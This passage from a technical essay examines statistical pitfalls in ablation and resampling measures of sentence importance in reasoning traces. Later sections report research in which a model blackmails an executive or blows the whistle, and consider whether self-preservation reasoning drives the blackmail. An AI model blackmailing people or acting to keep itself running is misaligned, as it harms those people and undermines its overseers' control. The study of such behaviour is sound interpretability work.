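rollouts in each set. Even then, a standard significance test at the 5% level would miss the effect about half the time. Neighbouring sentences can share rollouts, but a trace of 144 sentences would still take some 670 million tokens.

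Testing every sentence separately at the 5% level would also produce about seven false positives in a trace of 144 sentences with no real effects, and about 30 in one of 600 steps. Du and colleagues found that such tests give many false positives and that the usual correction for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect, especially in long traces. They instead assume that the chance of reaching the answer stays flat for a while and then jumps. An algorithm looks for the jumps, and all the rollouts between two jumps contribute to one estimate, so ten flat steps with 50 rollouts each give 500 rollouts. They count a step as consequential only if there is at least a 95% probability that it shifts the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

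For scores based on KL divergence, noise also introduces a bias. The divergence can't be negative, so random differences between two sets of rollouts always push it up. For a sentence with no effect, the expected score is roughly

(K − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where K is the number of possible answers and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two sets. With two answers and 100 rollouts in each set this is 0.01, as much as a true shift of seven points. If the filter for rewordings leaves only 10 rollouts in one set, it is about 0.055, as much as a shift of nearly 17 points. Sentences that the model usually rewrites in similar words can therefore rank too high. Computations are often of this kind, so the bias can't be the reason for their low counterfactual importance. Shuffling the rollouts between the two sets and recalculating the score many times gives an estimate of the bias, which the researcher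 can then subtract.

Noise also weakens the correlation between two measures, an effect known as attenuation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between sentences. If the errors of the two measures are independent, then approximately

observed rho = true rho × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the square root of the product is 0.63. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.20 by 0.63 suggests a true correlation of about 0.32. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be only about 0.63. This correction strictly applies to Pearson correlations, but it is a useful guide for rank correlations too.

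A researcher can easily estimate the reliability of a resampling score by splitting the rollouts into two halves, scoring every sentence on each half, and correlating the two lists of scores. Because each list uses only half the data, a correlation of r between them implies a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full set. A split-half correlation of 0.33 would give a reliability of 0.5, and raising that to 0.8 would take four times as many rollouts.

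*Thought Anchors* doesn't report the reliability of its resampling scores. Its split-half correlation of 0.67 describes how consistently attention heads act as receiver heads. Even so, noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Attention suppression on fixed text gives the same result on every run, so its reliability in this sense is 1. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 1 to 0.20, the resampling scores would need a reliability of 0.04, meaning that 96% of their variance was noise. With a more plausible reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.28. Noise in the resampling scores also shrinks the regression slope in proportion to their reliability. At 0.5, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.5, far above 0.013.

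Shared noise creates correlation where there is none, so a regenerated ablation score and a resampling score need separate baseline rollouts. If both scores used the same 100 baseline rollouts and no sentence had any effect, they would still have a correlation of about 0.5 when calculated as differences in answer rates, and about 0.25 when calculated from KL divergence. The suppression scores in *Thought Anchors* involve no rollouts, so they avoid this problem.

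### Sentences that hardly matter

Spearman's rho gives the order of the unimportant sentences as much weight as the order of the important ones. Du and colleagues found that consequential steps are fairly rare, so unimportant sentences usually make up most of the trace.

Suppose only ten of 100 sentences matter, and ablation and resampling both identify these ten and rank them in the same order. If independent noise determines how each measure ranks the other 90, the expected rho is only 0.27, even though the measures agree fully on the sentences that matter.

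Now suppose that the ablation measure ranks the ten most important sentences last and puts the other 90 in exactly the same order as resampling does. It is wrong about every sentence that a researcher would want to find. Ten sentences are out by 90 ranks and 90 sentences by 10 ranks, so

rho = 1 − 6 × (10 × 90² + 90 × 10²) / (100 × 9,999) = 0.46.

A useless ablation measure can have a higher rank correlation with behavioural importance scores than a useful one. This could happen if ablation effects and importance scores both depended weakly on sentence length and the ablation missed the effects of plans.

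Top-k overlap, the number of sentences in the top k of both lists, separates the two cases. With k = 10, the overlap is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. As a baseline, two random sets of ten sentences from a 144-sentence trace share 0.7 sentences on average, and share three or more about 2% of the time. The result depends on k, so it is best to fix k in advance or report several values.

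Another remedy is to treat scores within the noise as tied. If both measures in the first case gave the same 90 sentences a score of zero, rho would rise from 0.27 to 1. The cutoff should come from an estimate of the noise, such as one based on the shuffled rollouts above, because a cutoff chosen after seeing the correlation could produce almost any result.

The Pearson correlation would give the important sentences more weight, but it can give far too much weight to a single one. In one comparison in *reward-lens*, the Pearson correlation was 0.42 and highly significant, while Spearman's rho was 0.125 and not significant. The paper attributes such differences to single extreme components among the 64. In a reasoning trace, one sentence like number 13 could have the same effect. Both correlations are easy to report, and a large gap between them is a good reason to look at the scatter plot.

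### Position, length and wording

Two measures can also correlate because both depend on a third property of the sentence. Suppose each correlates at 0.45 with position in the trace and they have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other will then be about 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20, the value found for suppression and resampling.

Distance is an obvious possible explanation for a correlation across pairs of sentences. JeaniceK and colleagues found that removing a sentence mostly affected the one immediately after it. Resampling effects probably fade with distance too, since the new text has more opportunities to drift from the original. If both effects fade, they will correlate across all pairs even if they rank pairs at the same distance completely differently.

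The higher correlation among nearby pairs is some evidence that distance isn't the whole explanation, because distance varies less among them. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the drop from immediate neighbours to sentences four apart may be steep. A better test would calculate rho separately for pairs one sentence apart, two apart, and so on, then average the results.

Length could also make the two measures correlate. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) scored 13,737 spans of text by how much the model's probability of the answer fell without them. Longer spans were more important, with a correlation of 0.56 in absolute value, so length alone would account for about 31% of the variance in importance. Part of this relationship must be real, because longer passages contain more information, but another measure could correlate with importance simply because it depends on length. But in *Reasoning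 Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, position and length were only weakly related to the importance that a classifier predicted from a step's activations. A model that combined many such surface features did better than chance but much worse than the classifier.

Shared wording could also make the two measures agree. In one drug case, JeaniceK and colleagues found that sentence 3 had a strong effect on sentence 19. Both contain the words "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", and they suspect that much of the effect comes from the model copying phrases. Resampling may respond to the same overlap, because a model is probably more likely to write a sentence when it has already written a similar one. Agreement on such a pair would tell us little about reasoning.

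A partial correlation removes the part that a third property z can explain:

rho_xy·z = (rho_xy − rho_xz rho_yz) / √((1 − rho_xz²)(1 − rho_yz²)).

If suppression and resampling each had a correlation of 0.4 with distance, correcting for distance would reduce the observed 0.20 to 0.04/0.84, or about 0.05. If each had a correlation of 0.2, it would only fall to about 0.17. The correction assumes a steady trend, so it works poorly for a property such as position if the middle of the trace matters most. Plans tend to come early, and if they are important because they are plans, correcting for position would also remove some genuine agreement.

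### Mixing traces

Some traces have larger scores throughout than others, because almost any sentence can shift the answer when the model is unsure of it, but almost none can when the model is confident. Pooling sentences from both kinds of trace can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within either kind.

Pooling sentences from different traces can produce a high rank correlation even when ablation and resampling scores are unrelated within each trace. For example, if two such traces have equal length and every sentence in the second scores higher on both measures than any sentence in the first, the pooled rho is about 0.75. This correlation shows only that both measures separate the two traces.

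Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by calculating rho within each trace before averaging. The spread between traces should be reported with the average, and the traces, not the sentences, should count as the independent observations. In a trace with 10,296 sentence pairs, the pairs are not independent, because each sentence belongs to 143 of them and neighbouring resampling scores share rollouts. Treating them as independent would give rho a standard error of 0.01, which would make even trivial correlations look significant.

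### Comparison with a simple baseline

A correlation between ablation and importance should be compared with the correlation that a much simpler measure achieves. Even a random ranking can do well on some tests. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* removes steps from a trace, starting with those ranked least important, for as long as the remaining steps still lead to the right answer. With a ranking based on the model's internals, between 18% and 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problems, compared with 22% to 33% with a random order. The internal ranking did better in nine of ten comparisons, but usually by only two to four percentage points. A ranking by another language model, which had access only to the text, did worse than the random order in all ten.

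Im and colleagues provide a similar baseline for a rank correlation. They gave models descriptions of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. Their trained module adds a vector, called an edit, at each token to imitate the effect of adding or removing the suggestion. They used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each edit contributes, then set edits to zero one at a time and measured the change in the next-token distributions. For each response, they compared the two measures on ten edits, the five with the largest estimated contributions and five chosen at random. As a control, they also ranked the edits by vector length.

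| Median rho with the effect of ablating the edit | Gemma-4-E4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated contribution | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Vector length alone gives a median correlation of 0.53, so the gradient method's 0.68 is weaker evidence for the method than it would seem without this control. The gradient method still seems to add something. If we treat the medians as ordinary correlations, its partial correlation after correcting for vector length is at least 0.49 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, however strongly the two predictors are related.

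The selection of edits probably also makes the correlations higher than a random sample of all the edits would give. Suppose the five top edits all have larger effects than the five random ones, and the method separates the two groups but can't order the edits within either. The expected rho is then 0.76, for the same reason that pooling two traces gives 0.75. Values of 0.58 and 0.68 are therefore compatible with a method that separates large effects from typical ones and does little else. That may be enough for screening, but it wouldn't justify relying on the exact order.

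These values also can't serve as a target for comparing ablation with resampling, because both of Im and colleagues' measures are internal, use a fixed response, and concern edits at single tokens. Their control would be easy to apply to sentences, however. A study could report how well length and position alone predict counterfactual importance and, for pairs of sentences, how well distance predicts the effect on the later one. Without such figures for *Thought Anchors*, we can't tell how much of the 0.20 comes from distance and length alone.

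## Why ablating one sentence usually changes little

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* gives the clearest evidence that single sentences rarely matter. In its appendix, four interventions on single steps, with the rest of each trace left in place, rarely affected whether the model could still give the right answer. The traces came from five open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, working on two sets of mathematics problems.

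To measure this, the researchers ended the trace with a phrase such as "So the answer is", sampled five completions and counted the correct ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they require at least four of the five to be correct. That standard would miss moderate effects. If deleting a step lowered the true success rate from 100% to 80%, the trace would still pass 74% of the time, compared with 3% if the rate fell to 30%. The appendix gives no figures, so its result probably rules out large effects for most steps but not moderate ones.

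The researchers attribute the result to redundancy, because the model can get the answer from other steps even without an important one. The design makes two of the other possible explanations unlikely. The model had to answer at once, so it couldn't repair the damage by writing more. The researchers also kept only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five when it answered without reasoning, so it rarely knew the right answer before the trace began.

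### The same information in several places

Suppose a trace states a needed value three times, and the model has an 80% chance of reading each statement correctly, independently of the others. It needs only one of them. Its chance of success is

with all three statements: 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992,

with one of them hidden: 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

Hiding one statement lowers the success rate by 3.2 percentage points, although that statement alone would have given the model an 80% chance of success. With 100 rollouts in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so an experiment of the usual size would often miss the effect. The effect can be smaller still if the readings aren't independent. If the model always reads either all of the statements or none, it succeeds 80% of the time whether there are three statements or two, so hiding one has no effect.

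Work on saving memory provides evidence that traces contain this kind of redundancy. Software can discard entries from the key-value cache during a long trace, and most methods try to predict which entries the model will need. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discarded entries at random instead. Whenever the cache exceeded a limit of about a quarter of a typical trace, they kept the whole question and a random selection of the other entries. The table compares this method with keeping the full cache and with a random selection that could also discard entries from the question.

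| Right answers (%) | Full cache | Question protected | Question not protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 93.9 | 87.4 | 45.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, mathematics (MATH500) | 92.2 | 91.0 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, science (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.2 | 53.0 | 23.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, science (GPQA-Diamond) | 70.7 | 67.8 | 43.4 |

Scores fell by 1 to 7 points when the model lost most of the trace, and by 16 to 48 points when it also lost parts of the question. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition, because the model keeps repeating the intermediate results it still needs, while the question appears only once.

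A second kind of redundancy arose because each attention head selected its own entries, so a token lost from one head could survive in another. Wang and colleagues inserted an invented fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into real traces and controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept it. The model retrieved the value in 3% of trials when only the best head kept the fact, 1% when only the next best did, 60% when both did, and 99% when all eight did.

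Attention suppression hides a sentence from every head, so only copies of its information elsewhere in the text can make up for the loss. On ordinary problems these copies seem to be enough. When all the heads discarded the same random positions, accuracy on MATH500 stayed within 0.3 points of what it was when each head chose its own. Keeping blocks of up to 64 tokens, about two sentences, instead of scattered tokens also made no difference.

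These results probably overstate the role of restatement in the text. The software discarded entries while the model was still writing, so the model could work out a lost value again. Later tokens had also attended to many of the discarded entries and may have stored some of their content. A complete mask that starts right after a sentence prevents later tokens from storing that sentence's content, so its effects could be larger.

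If redundancy explains a small effect, hiding something that the trace states only once should have a large one. Wang and colleagues tested this with a passcode that appeared once, long before the question that required it. The model never retrieved the passcode when cache entries were discarded at random, but it did 84% of the time with a method that favours keeping entries unlike the rest of the cache. They consider such facts rare in reasoning traces.

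In the simplest version of this account, a step is dispensable because other steps restate it, so steps that resemble earlier ones should matter less. But *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports a low correlation between each step's average similarity in wording to all earlier steps and the importance that a classifier predicted from its activations. However, an average over a hundred steps hardly changes when one of them is an exact duplicate, and it ignores copies that come later. The highest similarity to any other step would be a better test.

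### Repair in the text that follows

A model that continues its reasoning after a change can also correct the damage. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and altered the last step before the cut or added a new step there. Then they had the model write the rest eight times.

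Some of the changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others added random characters, a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, or replaced the step with a Wikipedia paragraph or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. In most cases, the models still answered nearly all the problems correctly in a majority of the eight continuations. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row, with some reasoning between them.

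The text a model writes after a change often shows it repairing its reasoning. After an irrelevant paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and that it should refocus. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. The share rose sharply right after a change, especially a harmful or irrelevant one, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

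It is less clear how much the doubt itself contributes. Traces that reached the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't. Von Recum and colleagues also added the word "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. At the earliest cut, this raised the share of problems where most answers were right by 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step. Without a test of "Wait" in unaltered traces, we can't tell how much of the gain is specific to repair.

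Repair takes extra text, which comparing final answers doesn't measure. The table shows how much longer the traces became, excluding the inserted material.

| Change to one step | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +1% | +8% |
| Random characters | +6% | +6% |
| Wrong step | +10% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +15% | +18% |
| Start of an unrelated trace | +22% | +35% |
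| Wikipedia paragraph | +54% | +167% |

Only part of the extra length comes from repair. The traces of Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew by about 400% even after a correct step, when there was nothing to repair.

An ablation study that regenerates text should therefore report the length of the rollouts as well as the answers. If hiding a sentence leaves the answers unchanged but makes the rollouts 15% longer, the sentence had saved the model some reasoning. The experiment by von Recum and colleagues gives only indirect evidence about hidden sentences, because a model can question a false fact, whereas it would have to derive the content of a hidden sentence again.

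Redundancy and repair can be told apart by comparing the model's accuracy when it is forced to answer right after the ablation with its accuracy when it can continue reasoning first. With redundancy, the model can answer correctly right away because the information is still available elsewhere. If the model depends on repair, the forced answer will often be wrong, and accuracy will return only when the model can continue.

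### An answer settled before the sentence

A sentence can't do much to an outcome that is already decided. In some tasks the decision seems to come before any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reasoning began, and averaged it separately over the questions that the model went on to answer with "yes" and with "no":

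w = mean(yes) − mean(no).

For a new question, they predicted the answer from how closely the model's activations pointed in the direction w. The usual score for such a predictor is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table also gives the average accuracy of the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

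| Task | AUC, lowest to highest model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | 86% | 86% |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 69% | 78% |

The prediction worked best on the two tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and worst on logical deduction, where the models seem to work out the answer as they write.

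Cox and colleagues also replaced all the reasoning with "...", because high predictability doesn't prove that the reasoning was unnecessary. They did this for each combination of model and task, using 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports questions, and in the larger one 52% of the answers changed. Removing one sentence will rarely change the answer where removing all the reasoning changes so few answers.

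These were ordinary chat models answering short questions, so the finding may not carry over to long reasoning traces. Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model. They could predict its answers with some success but could rarely change them by adding a multiple of w to the activations. The finding also can't explain the null result at the start of this section, because that study excluded problems the model could usually solve without reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues likewise chose problems whose outcome was uncertain.

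The answer can also become settled partway through a trace. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, the shortest opening part that was enough for a right answer averaged 34% to 64% of the steps, depending on the model and the problems. The steps after that point, on average a third or more of the trace, were therefore not needed to get the answer right.

Many of these late steps are checks. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classified 277,534 steps from mathematical reasoning by their function. People labelled 9,841 of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. Checks made after the model had reached an answer were mostly shallow and rarely led to a real revision. Deeper checks could have had more effect. When Chen and colleagues explicitly asked for fuller reflection in 62 cases where self-correction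 had failed, 43 ended in a correction.

A short calculation shows why a nearly settled outcome limits the effect of any sentence that the model is likely to write. Let p be the share of right answers among rollouts cut just before the sentence, and q the chance that the model writes a sentence with this meaning there. Let x be the share of right answers after such a sentence and y the share after any other. Then

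q x + (1 − q) y = p.

Because y can't be greater than 1,

x ≥ 1 − (1 − p)/q.

If 98% of rollouts are right and the model writes a given sentence half the time, at least 96% of the rollouts that continue from that sentence are right. If the model writes it only 10% of the time, that share could be as low as 80%. The limit doesn't apply to a sentence the model would almost never write, such as an inserted false fact, which could have any effect.

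A researcher can check whether the answer was already settled by looking at the rollouts cut just before the sentence. If nearly all of them give the same answer, a small effect is weak evidence about the sentence itself. If they are evenly split and the sentence still has no effect, a settled answer can't be the explanation.

### Small contributions from many sentences

Some influences are spread across many sentences. When Macar and colleagues copied hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The rise was gradual in most individual traces as well as in the average over 40 questions, so the gradual average does not come merely from combining traces that each jump suddenly at a different place.

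Suppose that the sentences written under a hint raise the share of hinted answers from 20% to 80% over a trace of 100 sentences. The average contribution is 0.6 percentage points per sentence. For an effect of that size to equal two standard errors, each set would need about

0.5 / 0.003² ≈ 56,000

rollouts. Testing the sentences one at a time would find nothing, although together they account for most of the answers.

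Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. For example, the models wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Ablation can't detect a missing "Wait", because there is no sentence to hide.

A résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote about the same résumé under a name typical of a Black woman and a name typical of a white man. They grouped the sentences by meaning and used a regression to estimate that an average of 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions passed through 16 of these groups. Sentences that appeared more often for one candidate tended to have effects in the matching direction, but the correlation was only 0.25. The 77.5% is a rough estimate because the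 regression relied on which sentences appeared with which decisions, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

In competition mathematics, by contrast, Du and colleagues found long flat stretches and a few large jumps. The tasks may explain the difference. A calculation error or a new method can decide a mathematics problem in one step, while a choice between candidates or multiple-choice options may depend on many considerations that add up. The methods also favour different patterns. Du and colleagues looked only for large jumps, so they would have missed a steady rise of half a point per sentence or recorded it as a few artificial jumps.

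A test by von Recum and colleagues also suggests that a property spread across many sentences can matter more than any one of them. They had another model paraphrase all the reasoning up to the cut, and checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand to confirm that they kept the meaning. Paraphrasing did more harm than any change to a single step, including the false facts. Only about 7% of the paraphrased sentences expressed doubt, less than half the usual share, and the models continued in the same confident style. In seven of the nine models, the traces became 22% to 62% shorter.

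Diffuse influence and redundancy can both explain why hiding one sentence has a small effect, but they predict different results as a researcher hides more sentences. If each sentence contributes a little, the answers should shift steadily. If several sentences contain the same value, the answers should change little until the last copy is hidden.

### Text the model would not have written

When a study replaces or inserts a sentence, the effect can also be small because the new sentence doesn't fit and the model ignores it. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from another trace are usually off-policy.

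Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy edits in a scenario where a model may blackmail an executive, and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour, for example by raising doubts, ethical concerns or other options. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or the same model's other traces. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. They made the insertions at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, and found similar results at random positions.

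Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed or exposed someone, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The table shows what happened in the text immediately after the insertion.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect, blackmail | Plan changed, blackmail | No effect, whistleblowing | Plan changed, whistleblowing |
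|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan.

Off-policy and on-policy sentences differ much less in their immediate effects than in their effects on the final outcome. In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the plan almost as often as an on-policy one, but it had little effect on the final decision. So the model more often seems to react to off-policy text and then return to its earlier course than to ignore the text altogether. Macar and colleagues also suggest that such edits trigger error correction.

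The comparison doesn't rule out that the on-policy sentences work better because of what they contain, rather than because the model wrote them. A sentence sampled at that point can refer to the people and plans in the trace, and it may commit the model to a specific course of action, which a general remark about ethics doesn't do. One could test this explanation by having a second model write sentences that are equally specific to the situation.

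This explanation applies more to corrupted or replaced sentences than to attention suppression, because hiding a sentence inserts no foreign text for the model to disregard. Where the explanation might apply, repeating the experiment with replacements sampled from the model itself would test it. If the effect grows, the earlier replacements probably helped keep it small.

### Small effects in regenerated text

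Measuring on fixed text can hide a sentence's influence on what the model writes next, but this isn't the only reason the effects are small. Von Recum and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after each change, and most of the effects were still small.

But their experiment was not designed to find sentences that matter. They used only problems that all the models had solved. They placed the changes at fixed fractions of the trace, so most of the altered steps were probably ordinary ones. They also counted whether a majority of the eight continuations were right, which hides moderate effects. If a change lowered the chance of a right answer from 100% to 80% on every problem, at least five of the eight continuations would still be right 94% of the time.

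Another of their tests shows that the earlier text mattered little on these problems. They made their changes 30% of the way through a trace, then had a different model continue it. The table gives the percentage of problems for which most answers were right.

| Model that wrote the rest | First part by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | First part by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | First part by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
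| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

When one model writes the first 30% of a reasoning trace and another writes the rest, the score depends almost entirely on which model writes the rest. The weakest model scored less than two points higher when it continued from the strongest model's text instead of its own. If the first 30% of a trace matters so little, a single sentence in it is unlikely to matter more.

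On problems where the outcome is open, regenerating the text reveals some sentences with large effects, such as sentence 13 in the base-16 trace, but they are a minority. Du and colleagues regenerated the text after every step and still found that few steps had much effect. Keeping the text fixed can therefore explain why an ablation misses an important plan, but it doesn't explain why most sentences have small effects under either method.

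### Not needed, but possibly used

An ablation compares the outcome with the whole context to the outcome with one sentence removed. A small difference shows that the model didn't need the sentence given the rest of the context, but the model may still have used it when it was present. In the example with three statements, the model may have read the value from the sentence that the researcher later hid, and read it from another when that sentence was gone.

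Experiments by Cox and colleagues show that models can use reasoning they do not need. On the questions about anachronisms, the models rarely changed their answers without the reasoning. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers. Deleting a sentence and corrupting it can therefore give opposite impressions of how much it matters.

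This distinction also affects the finding that self-preservation sentences have almost no effect on blackmail. Counterfactual++ importance excludes rollouts in which the idea returns after the cut, but the text before the cut stays the same. If the model had already written about its survival there, or if the emails about its shutdown were enough to raise the issue, removing one more sentence about it would change little even if the motive mattered. Macar and colleagues also found that inserting self-preservation sentences had little effect, which makes their conclusion more plausible. They describe the result as a null finding, not as definitive evidence that self-preservation plays no role.

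How much a null result can rule out also depends on its precision. With 100 rollouts in each set and an outcome that occurs about half the time, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true effect of up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. Such a result would justify saying that the sentence was not essential to the answer in that context, but not leaving it out of an account of how the model reached the answer.

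## Ablating several sentences together

Suppose a trace states a value twice and the model needs only one of the statements. Hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, but hiding both removes the value. Running more rollouts of single-sentence tests won't reveal this, because the true effect of hiding each sentence alone is zero.

The interaction between two sentences is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

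interaction(i, j) = E(i, j) − E(i) − E(j),

where E is the drop in the share of right answers when we hide the sentences in brackets. If each sentence is enough for the right answer, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the answer depends on both, as with two steps of one calculation, hiding either one already ruins it, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

In the earlier example, a value is stated three times and the model has an 80% chance of reading each statement. We assume that it always fails if it reads none of them.

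| Statements hidden | Success rate | Drop | Sum of single drops | Joint drop minus that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.960 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Two | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| All three | 0 | 0.992 | 0.096 | 0.896 |

Ablating one statement alone causes a drop of 0.032, which is the chance that the model reads that statement and neither of the others (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2). The single effects add up to only about a tenth of what the value contributes.

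### What else produces an interaction

Sentences can have a positive interaction without repeating each other. Suppose four unrelated sentences each add 1 to the log-odds of a right answer, which are 4 with all of them in place. Hiding one lowers the share of right answers from 98.2% to 95.3%, a drop of 2.9 points. Hiding all four lowers it to 50%, a drop of 48 points, although the single drops add up to only 12. The contributions add up in log-odds, but the share of right answers can't rise much above 98%, so each sentence seems unimportant while the others remain.

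KL divergence can show an interaction between two sentences even when their effects are additive, because it grows with the square of a small shift. Near even odds, if ablating either sentence alone shifts an answer's probability by 5 percentage points, each divergence is about 0.005. If ablating both shifts it by 10 points, the joint divergence is about 0.02, twice the sum of the individual divergences. It is therefore safer to calculate interactions from signed changes in probability, and to check whether they persist in log-odds.

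Interactions are also noisier than single effects. The formula for a pair of sentences combines four success rates, measured with everything visible, with each sentence hidden alone, and with both hidden. If each success rate is 50% and is estimated from 100 rollouts, the interaction's standard error is 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 2,500 rollouts per rate.

A trace of 144 sentences contains 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, too many to test them all by regeneration. Most methods for finding sentences that matter together either use a strategy to choose which groups to test or sample them.

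### Keeping only some of the steps

Instead of asking what happens without a group, a researcher can ask whether the rest is enough. The main experiments in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* do this by searching each trace for a small core of steps that still leads to the right answer. A trace with p steps has 2^p possible subsets, so the search is greedy:

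1. For every pair of steps, calculate how strongly a small change in the earlier step's input vectors would change the probabilities of the later step's tokens.
2. Start from the last step before the forced answer and work backwards, keeping the steps that influence it directly or through other steps.
3. Try removing the remaining steps one at a time, least influential first. After each removal, force an answer five times, and undo the removal if fewer than four answers are right.
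4. Put failed removals back in the queue, and stop when no further step can go.

The 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's traces average 109 steps on HARP, a collection of mathematics problems. The opening part that is enough for a right answer takes up about 60 of these, and the search reduces it to a core of roughly 17. All the steps outside the core can be removed together. Removing a single step from the full trace rarely did any harm, but by construction the core fails the test if any of its steps is removed, so a step that the full trace can do without may be necessary in the core.

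But the core can omit reasoning steps that matter. In the example with three statements, the search would keep one and discard the other two, depending only on the order of removal. For a classifier that predicts importance, the researchers label only the reasoning steps excluded in step 2 as removable. They leave those discarded in step 3 unlabelled because importance is a matter of degree. Leaving them unlabelled also reduces the risk of labelling identical statements differently.

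As in the single-step tests, five answers are too few to catch every harmful removal, and the search may try removing the same step again later. So some cores are probably too small, with true success rates well below the intended 80%. Testing each final core on a fresh set of answers would give a better estimate of its true success rate.

The search has a second condition, because a shortened trace can be enough and still be text the model would hardly ever write. The researchers call this condition attainability and calculate it from perplexity (PPL):

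attainability = 1 − (PPL(subset) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(immediate answer) − PPL(full trace)).

A subset has to score at least 0.8. This standard is lenient because the score compares the subset's perplexity with that of stating the right answer with no reasoning. For example, if the perplexity were 2 with the full trace and 22 with no reasoning, a subset with a perplexity of 6 would pass. Moving the threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 barely changed the size of the cores, which suggests that this condition rarely prevented a removal.

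Before the search, the researchers delete every step that gives the answer on its own. This is also a joint ablation, and it did far more damage than removing single steps. By the paper's counts, 29% to 67% of the correct traces, depending on the model and the problems, no longer led reliably to the right answer.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports the opposite for a narrower group of sentences. Removing every sentence that declares the answer, about 3% to 11% of the words, reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. The choice of sentences probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because a final calculation can be enough to determine the answer without declaring it, and only the first study would delete that calculation.

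In the same paper, accuracy fell almost linearly as longer stretches were removed from the end of the reasoning. This is more consistent with many sentences each making a small contribution than with a few results being repeated, although curves for individual questions would be more informative than the average.

### Dividing the joint effect

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives every sentence a score that takes the interactions into account. Imagine revealing the sentences in random order and recording how much each one raises the success rate when it appears. A sentence's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

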